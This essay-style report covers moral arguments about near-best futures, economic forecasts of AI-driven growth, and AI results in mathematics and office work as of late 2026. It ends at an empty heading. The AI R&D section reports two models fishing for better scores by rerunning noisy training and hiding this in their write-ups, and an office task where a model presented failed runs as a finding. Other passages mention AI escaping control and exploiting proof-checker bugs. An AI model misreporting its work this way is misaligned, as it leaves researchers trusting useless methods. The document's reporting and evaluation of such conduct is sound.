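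A future could be worth far less than the best possible one without being bleak for anyone in it. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against assuming that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one would be barren. Our own world with all its pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value that is possible.

### Which moral views make a near-best future hard to reach

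Forethought measures the value of a future by comparing it to gambles. A future is worth 50% if it is as good as a gamble with equal chances of the best feasible future and extinction, and a near-best future is worth more than 90%.

If value rises in proportion to the resources that people use well, without any limit, hardly any future would come close to the best possible one. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Even if people settled all the reachable galaxies, they would have to devote most of them to whatever produces the most good per unit of energy, and they don't agree on what that is.

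Forethought argues that most views that put an upper limit on value do not make a near-best future any easier to reach. Such a limit could mean that a hundred billion wonderful lives would be nearly as good as anything can get. But the limit might apply to the universe as a whole, which may contain countless other civilisations. Humanity would then add only a tiny share of the total value, and over so small a range the curve relating value to resources is almost straight. The value humanity adds would therefore still rise nearly in proportion to the resources it uses.

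The ceiling could instead apply only to what humanity adds. If the theory limits the good and the bad separately and then combines them, one star system of misery among 10²² flourishing ones can eliminate more than half of the possible value. If it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, near-best futures become easy to reach, but the theory then has strange implications. A future with a million galaxies of misery, balanced exactly by enough galaxies of happiness, would be worth no more than extinction, and adding a single utopia around one star would make that future near-best.

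Forethought concludes that the correct moral view probably makes a near-best future hard to reach. A reader could conclude instead that scoring whole universes with a single number is a mistake. Its essay considers only views that can rank any two prospects, but someone may reasonably think some futures are too different to rank.

The choice of view can reverse practical advice. Forethought compares a cautious option with an ambitious one. The cautious option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The table gives their expected values, based on the essay's illustrative figures, with the near-best future valued at 1, extinction at 0, and the dystopia treated as the worst feasible future.

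| How value behaves | Common-sense utopia | Dystopia | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit in either direction | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Limited in both directions | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Limited above but not below | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

If value has no limit in either direction, the ambitious option is about twelve times better than the cautious one, despite a one-in-five chance that everyone dies.

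### Could such reasoning endanger humanity?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that people at AI companies who want to maximise total wellbeing might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs. If an AI could get far more happiness than a person from each unit of energy, giving it nearly everything would produce the most wellbeing. In a paper, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe a compromise that leaves humans 0.01% of resources, but Hendrycks doubts that anyone could control events precisely enough to guarantee even that. He also imagines that if people voted democratically to keep humans in charge, a utilitarian who thought the vote a moral disaster might release an AI capable of overturning it.

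Hendrycks's evidence about the people involved is weaker than his philosophical argument. He cites one researcher's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would accept extinction because AI would be morally superior to humans, and he concedes that perhaps none of the influential people he discusses would endorse it. Utilitarians also have their own reason to be careful, because an AI that escapes its makers' control would pursue whatever goals it happened to have, and these probably wouldn't include anyone's bliss.

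That reason doesn't apply to someone who is convinced that a particular AI has excellent values. The view that value is unlimited then offers people little other protection, because eight billion deaths count for very little against the value of 20 billion galaxies. A rule about how to act would still protect them. Forethought distinguishes between judging that a gamble has the better expected outcome and thinking it right to take it, since people may have a duty not to impose such risks on others. Anyone who uses these calculations to advise a government needs to add that distinction, because the calculations only compare expected outcomes.

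Hendrycks would replace impartiality with Eigenism, a theory in which people give more weight to the wellbeing of those more closely connected to them. This gives humans a reason not to let AI replace them, but also a reason to care less about distant strangers, which many moral traditions would reject.

### Whether people would aim for the best future

Even if very few possible futures are near-best, one could be easy to reach if people aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers design them to fly. Forethought considers two ways future people might reach a near-best future. Most of them might come to share the right moral view and act on it, or a minority might do so and bargain with the rest.

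There is some reason to hope that people's moral views will converge. People with very different outlooks already agree that health and prosperity are good, and most societies have turned against slavery. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning. If people became millions of times richer than they are today, they might run out of selfish uses for their money and spend the rest on doing good.

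Forethought doubts that these forces are strong enough. Health is useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about it reveals little about people's ultimate aims. Different aims could lead to increasingly different outcomes, just as two people who walk from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Groups that suffered injustice helped bring about much past progress by protesting. Chickens can't protest, and digital minds might never do so if their designers made them content to serve. Generosity also seems limited, since the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return.

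The essay also argues that convergence is doubtful whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may be so strange that people will avoid learning them, or ignore them once they have. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to end up with the same ones.

Trade requires less of people. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a smaller group wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep our galaxy and the minority could take all the others, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Forethought considers this kind of trade the most likely route to a mostly great future. Trade works best when the groups want different things. If two groups each wanted every galaxy for incompatible purposes, they could only divide the galaxies, and each would get about half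 of what it wanted.

Bargaining also rewards threats. A group that hates suffering will give up a lot to prevent it, so a ruthless group could threaten to create suffering unless its demands are met. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that some groups might carry out their threats and that the future could end up "worse than nothing". Even without threats, a majority could ban the goods that a minority values most. And if a small group controls superintelligence, as in the less deadly ending of *AI 2027*, nobody else has anything to bargain with.

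MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. These arguments moved him close to 10%, and after more analysis he settled on 5 to 10%, according to Forethought. His estimate rose at least fivefold without any new observation of the world, so the exact figure in the calculation that made flourishing 36 times larger than survival deserves little confidence.

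### Would today's choices last?

Small improvements to the future matter on this scale only if they last. A sceptic might say that the effects of laws, empires and values all fade eventually, so that only extinction is permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that this wouldn't justify Maxipok, because it would support protecting only the survival of some civilisation that began with humans. An AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation would meet that standard, so work on keeping AI under control would lose its priority.

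The paper also argues that lasting lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. It could come about through a self-copying AI that enforces a constitution indefinitely, or through the settlement of space. Star systems are so far apart that whoever holds one may be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker, for instance with clouds of dust or by threatening to destroy what the attacker wants. If so, the first division of space could last as long as the stars. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, another essay in MacAskill's series, argues more broadly that people will gain more control over the future and that fewer disruptions will upset their decisions.

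This is a large extrapolation, because the most durable human institutions have lasted a few thousand years and the argument concerns billions. Exact copying can preserve an AI's instructions, but they may still fail in a situation nobody foresaw. But lock-in only has to be fairly likely for the argument to work. Even a 10% chance that the first laws on digital minds will last indefinitely would be a good reason to write those laws carefully or give them an expiry date.

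### Three defences of all-or-nothing

If people's choices can last, Maxipok depends on whether likely futures fall into two groups. One argument that they do is that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is nearly perfect. *Beyond Existential Risk* responds with the example of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it to prevent a change of heart, so the value of that world could fall almost anywhere.

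Another defence is that value may have an upper limit low enough for most futures in which humanity survives to come close to it. But the limit would still have to be high enough for the present world to fall far below it, which leaves only a narrow range. There also seems to be no matching lower limit. A hell ten times as large is plausibly about ten times as bad, so bad futures would vary enormously in value instead of clustering near zero.

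The remaining defence is that the best use of resources is so much better than any other that the rest are nearly worthless by comparison. The evidence for this is slight and mixed. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, which suggests that experience has less extreme peaks. The paper takes no position on this and offers a reply that doesn't depend on it. Different groups may control different shares of the universe, so if a third of it goes to the best use, the future achieves about a third of its possible value.

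This reply is the strongest because it doesn't depend on settling what is best. But it assumes that power remains divided. Under a single permanent ruler, the outcome would again be close to all or nothing.

Forethought's arguments are in some tension with each other. If the best use of resources is ten times better than ordinary good uses, a near-best future is hard to reach, but many futures could have intermediate value. If it is 10,000 times better, a near-best future is still hard to reach, but Dichotomy becomes much more plausible. Permanently settling for common-sense utopia would then count as an existential catastrophe because humanity would have lost most of its potential, though few people would use that term for a world in which everyone was happy.

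### Would never building advanced AI waste the future?

An argument against abstaining from advanced AI relies on the same definition. If humanity can settle other star systems or create vast numbers of happy minds only with advanced AI, then never building it would lose most of the future's value, even if life on Earth remained pleasant.

How much a civilisation would lose by never building advanced AI depends on the moral view. On the unlimited view in the table, a common-sense utopia without advanced AI would achieve only 0.0001 of the possible value. If building AI led either to catastrophe or to a future worth 0.05, building it would be better than never building it even with a 99% chance of catastrophe, since 1% of 0.05 is 0.0005. On the limited views, common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, so risking catastrophe for a future worth 0.9 would be better only if the chance of catastrophe were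 below about 11%. That threshold would be higher if people could not reach common-sense utopia without AI, which is quite possible, since many people would go on dying of diseases that AI might have cured.

The argument also depends on advanced AI being necessary. Nobody has ruled out that people could settle other stars without it, but more slowly. If it took them an extra 10,000 years, the delay would take up one part in 100,000 of a billion-year future.

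Few proposals to restrain AI would ban it forever. Plan A, for example, would delay superintelligence by only ten years. The entry on *Astronomical waste* in an online reference work on effective altruism notes that writers now usually use the phrase for failed or flawed expansion, and less often for delay. On the impersonal view, a delay is worthwhile if it prevents more risk than it adds. If waiting a century carried a 1% chance of extinction from other causes but cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 5%, humanity's chance of avoiding both would rise from 90% to about 94%.

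A delay could become permanent if civilisation collapsed in the meantime and never recovered, or if some authority enforced a ban on every later generation. Such an authority would itself be a form of lock-in, because it would need to monitor laboratories and data centres worldwide indefinitely.

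## Economic models of AI-driven abundance

How much humanity would lose by delaying advanced AI depends partly on how much it could produce, and economists disagree enormously about that. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) contrasts Amodei's projection of 10 to 20% growth a year with an estimate by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, that AI will add about 0.5% in total over a decade. Amodei's rates would make the economy 2.6 to 6.2 times its present size after ten years, while Acemoglu's figure equals about three months of normal American growth. Most of the gap comes from a few assumptions about how many tasks AI can take over, how soon, and how much the remaining tasks limit total output.

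### Why replacing labour could speed up growth

In a standard model, output (Y) depends on capital such as machines and buildings (K), on labour (L), and on productivity (A), which reflects how much people know about using the other two:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%, because the same number of workers must run twice as many machines. Investment can't create more workers, so in the long run living standards rise mainly because new ideas raise productivity (A).

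AI that could do any job would change this, because a company could then buy labour the way it buys machines. Doubling both K and L doubles output. It also doubles the number of researchers, and although new ideas have become harder to find, more research still produces more of them. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate implying that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Doubling K and L therefore multiplies output by 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. If people keep investing the same share of their income, investment is now 2.5 times as large, while the stock of machines and AI workers is only twice as large. The stock therefore grows faster than before, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

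A similar feedback loop may have operated for most of history. Better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth gradually sped up. The loop weakened in the 20th century as population growth slowed in richer countries, but it would return if companies could build AI workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output is more than 30% above its highest previous level. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, recovery from a disaster does not count. Growth of 30% a year is about ten times the usual rate in rich countries. At that rate, output doubles every 2.6 years and rises almost fourteenfold in a decade.

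They calculate that growth could pass this threshold even without new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. From chip prices and a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, they get a cost of $15,000 for an AI that does one person's work. At that price, saving a fifth of income would be enough, as Western countries have done in the past. But if the brain performs ten times as much computation, which is also plausible, the cost is $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 hardware prices. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots, which many jobs would require.

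Epoch AI, a research group, built a more detailed version of the feedback loop in *GATE* (2025). In this model, investment pays for chips and better algorithms, which allow AI to do more tasks. This raises output, and part of the increase pays for more AI. The model includes delays in building new capacity, and users can set how much computing power full automation would need. Its simplifications include a fixed list of tasks, an unlimited supply of data for AI, and a benevolent planner who decides how much to invest. *GATE* calculates what follows from a user's assumptions about automation but does not test those assumptions.

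### Why the slowest tasks set the pace

Most production needs many different tasks. A hospital with free, perfect diagnosis still needs nurses and clean beds, and it can't replace them with more diagnosis. Economists call such tasks complements. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the lower σ is, the more the scarcest tasks limit output.

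Suppose an economy has two equally important groups of tasks and σ is 0.5. If X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each, output is

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂)

Both amounts are 1 today, so output is 1. If AI makes the first group free and unlimited, the term 0.5/X₁ shrinks to zero and output rises to 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. Output can't go any higher unless the second group improves too.

According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), if tasks that account for a share s of costs become free and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). The table applies this formula to several cases.

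| Tasks that become free | Output multiplies by, if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (one-third) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of all tasks | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, at which free cognitive work of every kind raises output by just under a fifth.

These figures assume that the remaining tasks gain no workers or capital. In practice, some displaced accountants would retrain as nurses or electricians, and investment would move too. Erdil and Besiroglu let all workers and capital move to the tasks that AI can't do. In the example above, this doubles X₂, so output rises fourfold instead of twofold. The difference grows as AI takes over more tasks. If 90% of tasks become free and σ is 0.3, output rises 2.7-fold if no workers or capital move and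 27-fold if they all do. The real figure would presumably start near the lower number and rise as people learned new jobs.

Economists also disagree about σ itself. Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45 to 0.87, taken from research on how easily capital can replace labour in the American economy. In Jones and Tonetti's model, σ measures how easily one task can replace another. That is harder than replacing labour with capital, because firms can switch a task from workers to machines. This is a good reason to suspect that σ is below Erdil and Besiroglu's range, but nobody has measured it in an economy where machines do most of the cognitive work.

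### Where the forecasts part ways

Acemoglu's estimate of the productivity gain from AI is small mainly because he expects AI to take over few tasks within ten years. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. For example, if AI cut the cost of 5% of tasks by 13%, productivity would rise by 0.05 × 0.13, or 0.65%. His upper estimate for the decade is 0.66%. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that Acemoglu now expects a gain of about 0.55%, with AI profitably automating only about 5% of tasks in the near term.

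Acemoglu also told Lichtenberg that enormous gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", which he doubts is near. His estimate therefore describes AI much weaker than advanced AI. He could be right about the next ten years, and Erdil and Besiroglu right about what happens once machines can do most jobs. The multiplication also works best for small changes. It would miss much of the effect of an AI that transformed research, because new ideas would change the costs of tasks the AI was never used for.

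The Stanford economist Charles Jones accepts that AI may become far more capable but still expects slow growth for a long time. Average income in the United States has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines and computers. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes him as saying that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, although nobody is 100 million times more productive. Jones suspects that such inventions kept growth from slowing, and AI could be the next of them.

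Jones and Tonetti simulate a future in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. In one version, machines' productivity relative to people's rises 3.6% a year at the tasks machines perform, as it has in American business since 1950. Economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be if growth had stayed constant. In the other version, machines' relative productivity rises 9.5% a year throughout the economy, as it has in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must fail before that date.

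*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to these weak links, the scarce tasks that hold back everything else. But Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 in both versions and the results still differ greatly, so the speed at which machines improve matters at least as much. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), by a blogger who heard Jones speak, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The historical record can't settle this, and it is less reliable than the precise numbers suggest, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they call heroic.

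A few years of ordinary growth wouldn't settle whether growth will eventually explode. Jones and Tonetti run the slower version of their model with three different endings. In one, machines eventually do everything. In another, 3% of tasks always need people, and in the last, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Growth looks the same in all three for about 75 years. It then explodes in the first case, while in the second it eventually falls to about 0.5% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu find a similar pattern if firms automate 1% of tasks every year. Growth is slow at first and extremely fast at the end, because the tasks that still need people hold it back until they are automated too.

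So the two camps largely agree about what full automation would do, but disagree about whether and when it will happen. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that widespread automation will lead to explosive growth this century. They warn against confidence in that estimate because it applies growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

### Electricity, chips and other physical limits

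An AI system can copy itself in minutes, but each copy needs a chip to run on and electricity to power it. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, or 3% of the world's demand, up from 485 in 2025. That is growth of about 14% a year, less than half the rate that counts as explosive, even though data centres are one of the fastest-growing parts of the energy system. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* forecasts that total demand will grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027.

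For now, physical supplies are a bigger obstacle than money. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects 75% more in 2026, though they increasingly need outside investors. But the IEA also expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and manufacturers are struggling to meet them. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting for a grid connection, including power plants, batteries and data centres. Better equipment and more flexible rules could connect up to 1,600 gigawatts of them in the near term. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also lists transformers, new transmission lines and advanced chip packaging as bottlenecks.

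These shortages make explosive growth before 2030 hard to imagine, but they are weaker evidence about the 2030s and 2040s. The IEA thinks demand could exceed its projections after 2030, as investment relieves the bottlenecks. The energy needed for a given AI task has also recently fallen at least tenfold a year, although newer uses, such as video and long chains of reasoning, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

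In the longer run, land and energy would limit growth, but these limits are high. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth receives about 1,000 times as much energy from the sun as people now use, and that built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. If output needed land and energy in the same proportions as today, it could grow perhaps a hundredfold, which would take about 18 years at 30% a year. These limits would eventually stop explosive growth, but only after it had transformed the world, and reaching them would mean building over most farms and forests.

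A bigger doubt is how quickly anyone can build. China, the best modern example, sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in its best years. Explosive growth would require factories, power stations and robots to multiply twice as fast as China grew in those best years. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is possible if AI helps build them. They also think regulation is unlikely to hold growth back for decades, because governments would gain so much by allowing AI. A verified international agreement such as Plan A would test that belief.

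### Who would receive the income

An economy can grow at any of these rates and still leave most people poorer. Wages depend on what people can do that machines can't do more cheaply. If an AI does an accountant's work for $5,000 a year, no employer has much reason to pay a human accountant more than that, however rich the country becomes. An electrician might do very well in the same economy, because cheap planning and design would mean more buildings to wire.

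The three outcomes in Jones and Tonetti's model divide income very differently. If machines take over every task, all income eventually goes to the owners of capital. If 3% of tasks always need people, the owners' share falls to zero, because machine output becomes so plentiful that it is worth almost nothing and only human work stays scarce. In the intermediate case, owners keep a little over a third, about as much as now. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) gives the general principle that bottlenecks earn high returns, and he expects that wages can stay high for at least a while.

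The model treats workers as interchangeable, so the outcome that favours labour might not benefit most workers. If the tasks left to humans required rare talents, a small group would earn nearly all the wages.

Average income can rise while most people become poorer. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of capital 40. AI then triples output to 300 but cuts the workers' share to 10%. Workers together now receive 30, half of what they had before, so people who live on wages and own little capital are worse off even though average income has tripled. If output had grown tenfold, the same 10% share would have given workers 100, more than their original 60. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), a post on an economics blog, makes this point against looking only at labour's share of income. Redistribution is hardest if AI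 replaces many workers but growth stays ordinary, because there is then little extra income to share.

The post suggests replacing American payroll taxes, which raise about 6% of GDP, with a broad tax on consumption. Workers would keep more of their pay, owners of capital would pay tax when they spent their profits, and people without earnings could receive transfers.

The economist Philip Trammell argues that once capital can fully replace labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to whoever was richest at the time of the change, or to their heirs, and in particular to those who save the most. A tax on consumption would do little to prevent this, because people who save nearly everything would pay little of it. Trammell thinks only a global and steeply progressive tax on capital, or on the income from it, could keep inequality from becoming extreme. His forecast assumes that the rich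 do not become far more generous and that AI makes the world stable enough for fortunes to survive indefinitely. In the past, wars, revolutions and careless heirs have broken up most large fortunes.

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs argue that if wages fall sharply, people will need either a share of capital ownership or public benefits to live on. They also argue that society should let people stop working as machines produce more, beginning with those who produce least and like their jobs least. This would reverse welfare systems that push the least productive people into work.

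Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts strongly prefer targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supports larger schemes, including a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Retraining makes sense if the weak links last, since there will be jobs to retrain for, but it would do little for workers under full automation. A basic income could help in either case, but only if the government keeps paying it after it no longer needs its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that every government would.

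### What GDP leaves out

GDP measures the market value of what an economy produces, so it can miss some of the most important things AI might do. A cheap pill that prevented most heart disease might even lower GDP, because hospitals would sell fewer operations. Conversable Economist suggests that better health, perhaps including several more decades of healthy life for people now alive, could matter more than any effect on growth. Much of what Amodei hopes for in medicine could therefore happen even if growth is as slow as in the models, although slow clinical trials and other weak links could delay cures too.

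GDP also leaves out free services, but so far the omission seems small. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5% a year. Leisure, which GDP also leaves out, may matter more. If people chose to work half as much because they had enough, GDP would be lower than it could have been, and Jones would consider that a good thing.

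GDP can also rise without making anyone better off. It includes investment, so an economy that used nearly all its new output to build more chips and factories could double in size every few years while households consumed no more than before. After human disempowerment, machines might run an enormous economy for purposes that no person had chosen, and GDP growth would still be high.

Bottlenecks may limit AI's benefits more than its dangers, because an attacker can disrupt a system by breaking any one of its essential parts. An AI that is far better than people at software but at nothing else adds little to output, since other tasks hold the economy back. But Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that somebody could use the same AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

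## Benefits measured so far

Amodei's forecast and the faster economic models both assume that cheap intelligence will quickly lead to better health and higher incomes. By December 2026, AI is capable enough for part of that assumption to be tested. An AI can do well on a task, such as finding tumours in a set of stored scans, without being useful to any hospital, and hospitals can adopt it without their patients living longer. There is now plenty of evidence that AI does well on tasks, but evidence that it has changed people's lives is much harder to find.

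### A proof too long to read

AI has made its most impressive progress in mathematics. Mathematicians have a good estimate of how many prime numbers lie below any given number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a conjecture that tightly limits how far the true count can differ from that estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude.

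An Anthropic mathematician claims to have solved the Riemann hypothesis using Claude. His written argument took up more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), so instead of an ordinary paper he released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

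Nobody can read so much code, so everything depends on the checking. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof the next day after establishing four things:

1. The formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it there.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
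3. The code proves exactly that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof doesn't exploit a fault in the checking software. Several checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, all accepted it.

The last check mattered more in 2026 than it would have before, because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people wondered whether an AI asked for a difficult proof might look for a bug to exploit instead. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner describes writing one of the checkers. He has never seen an AI look for such a bug without being told to, but he still wrote his checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

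Alpöge contributed substantially to the proof. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started with an easier version of the setting and steered Claude towards one in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude supplied a crucial step near the end. The work took months. In August, Anthropic described an earlier attempt in which Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had produced a smaller related result.

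Other results needed less human direction. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report by Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, who contrasts Alpöge's months of work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. In July Alpöge used another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when formulas built from powers of several variables can be reversed. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that a friend suggested the problem and that the model worked on it during the World Cup final. The model found a counterexample, which several mathematicians checked by calculation.

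### What mathematicians have gained

The Riemann proof has so far been useful only to mathematicians. They had spent decades proving results that assumed the hypothesis was true, and all of those results are now proven outright. But mathematicians can't yet learn much from the proof itself. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects that extracting its ideas from the code will take years.

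AI has also become a practical tool for checking human work. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a Stanford mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of its posting, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

Mathematicians' habits are changing too. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, mentions that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back a result because nobody had yet verified it in Lean. However, if an AI translates a written argument into Lean, the computer checks only the translation. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow,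 does not correspond to the written proof. Readers can rely on the Lean version to know whether the theorem is true, but the written proof they study to understand why may be a different argument.

The speed surprised forecasters, who a week earlier had expected a proof in about 2035, according to a comment by Yudkowsky quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Yudkowsky argues that the same methods should make AI very good at any task with a definite test, including improving AI itself. If he is right, what happened in mathematics will later happen in every field where a computer can score the answers.

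### When the test is expensive and noisy

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment close to this, in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new way of training AI. The researchers chose a recent technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about it. Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method. The researchers then compared any improvement with what the paper's human authors had achieved.

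OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% of the human improvement on a generous reading. The figure fell to 15% after the researchers accounted for how much its method slowed training and excluded gains from repeated runs. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5, which had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July, produced no real improvement.

Both models reported more success than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and kept the best scores. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A researcher who trusted the reports would have adopted two useless methods.

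This weakens the case that AI will soon master anything testable, because a training method can be tested with a numerical score. But that score is less reliable than a Lean check, which gives the same answer every time and rejects a proof with a single bad step. A training run costs money and takes hours, and its result is partly luck, so a system that optimizes for the highest score can do well without discovering anything. Tests in most of science are more like training runs than Lean checks.

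Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published technique. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments, so carrying out a known idea was difficult too. The test covered only one invention and a fixed budget, and it provides little evidence about what a model might do with months of expert guidance, which Claude had on the Riemann hypothesis. Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

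### Ordinary office work

Epoch also tested models on the work its own staff do. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Reviewers graded the output against the standards they apply to employees. The two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

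Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the instructions were clear, than at work that required judgment.

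By November the best score had risen. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) again tested six models and again found that none met the standard for employees. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. If the rounds are comparable, the score of Anthropic's best model rose 17 points in a few weeks.

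A model that scores 82% may save less than 82% of the work, because people still have to check and repair its drafts. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to write a report. If checking an AI's draft takes four hours and repairing it takes three more, the AI saves only three hours. A slightly better model whose drafts needed no checking would save all ten. Most of the benefit may therefore come only when a model is reliable enough for people to stop checking its work. Epoch has reached that point with one task, making basic charts. It dropped the task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets the charts right the first time, and staff now partly automate that step.

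Even a model that passed every test of this kind could do only part of the economy's work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, judges Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He points out that this definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

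### Drugs and diagnosis

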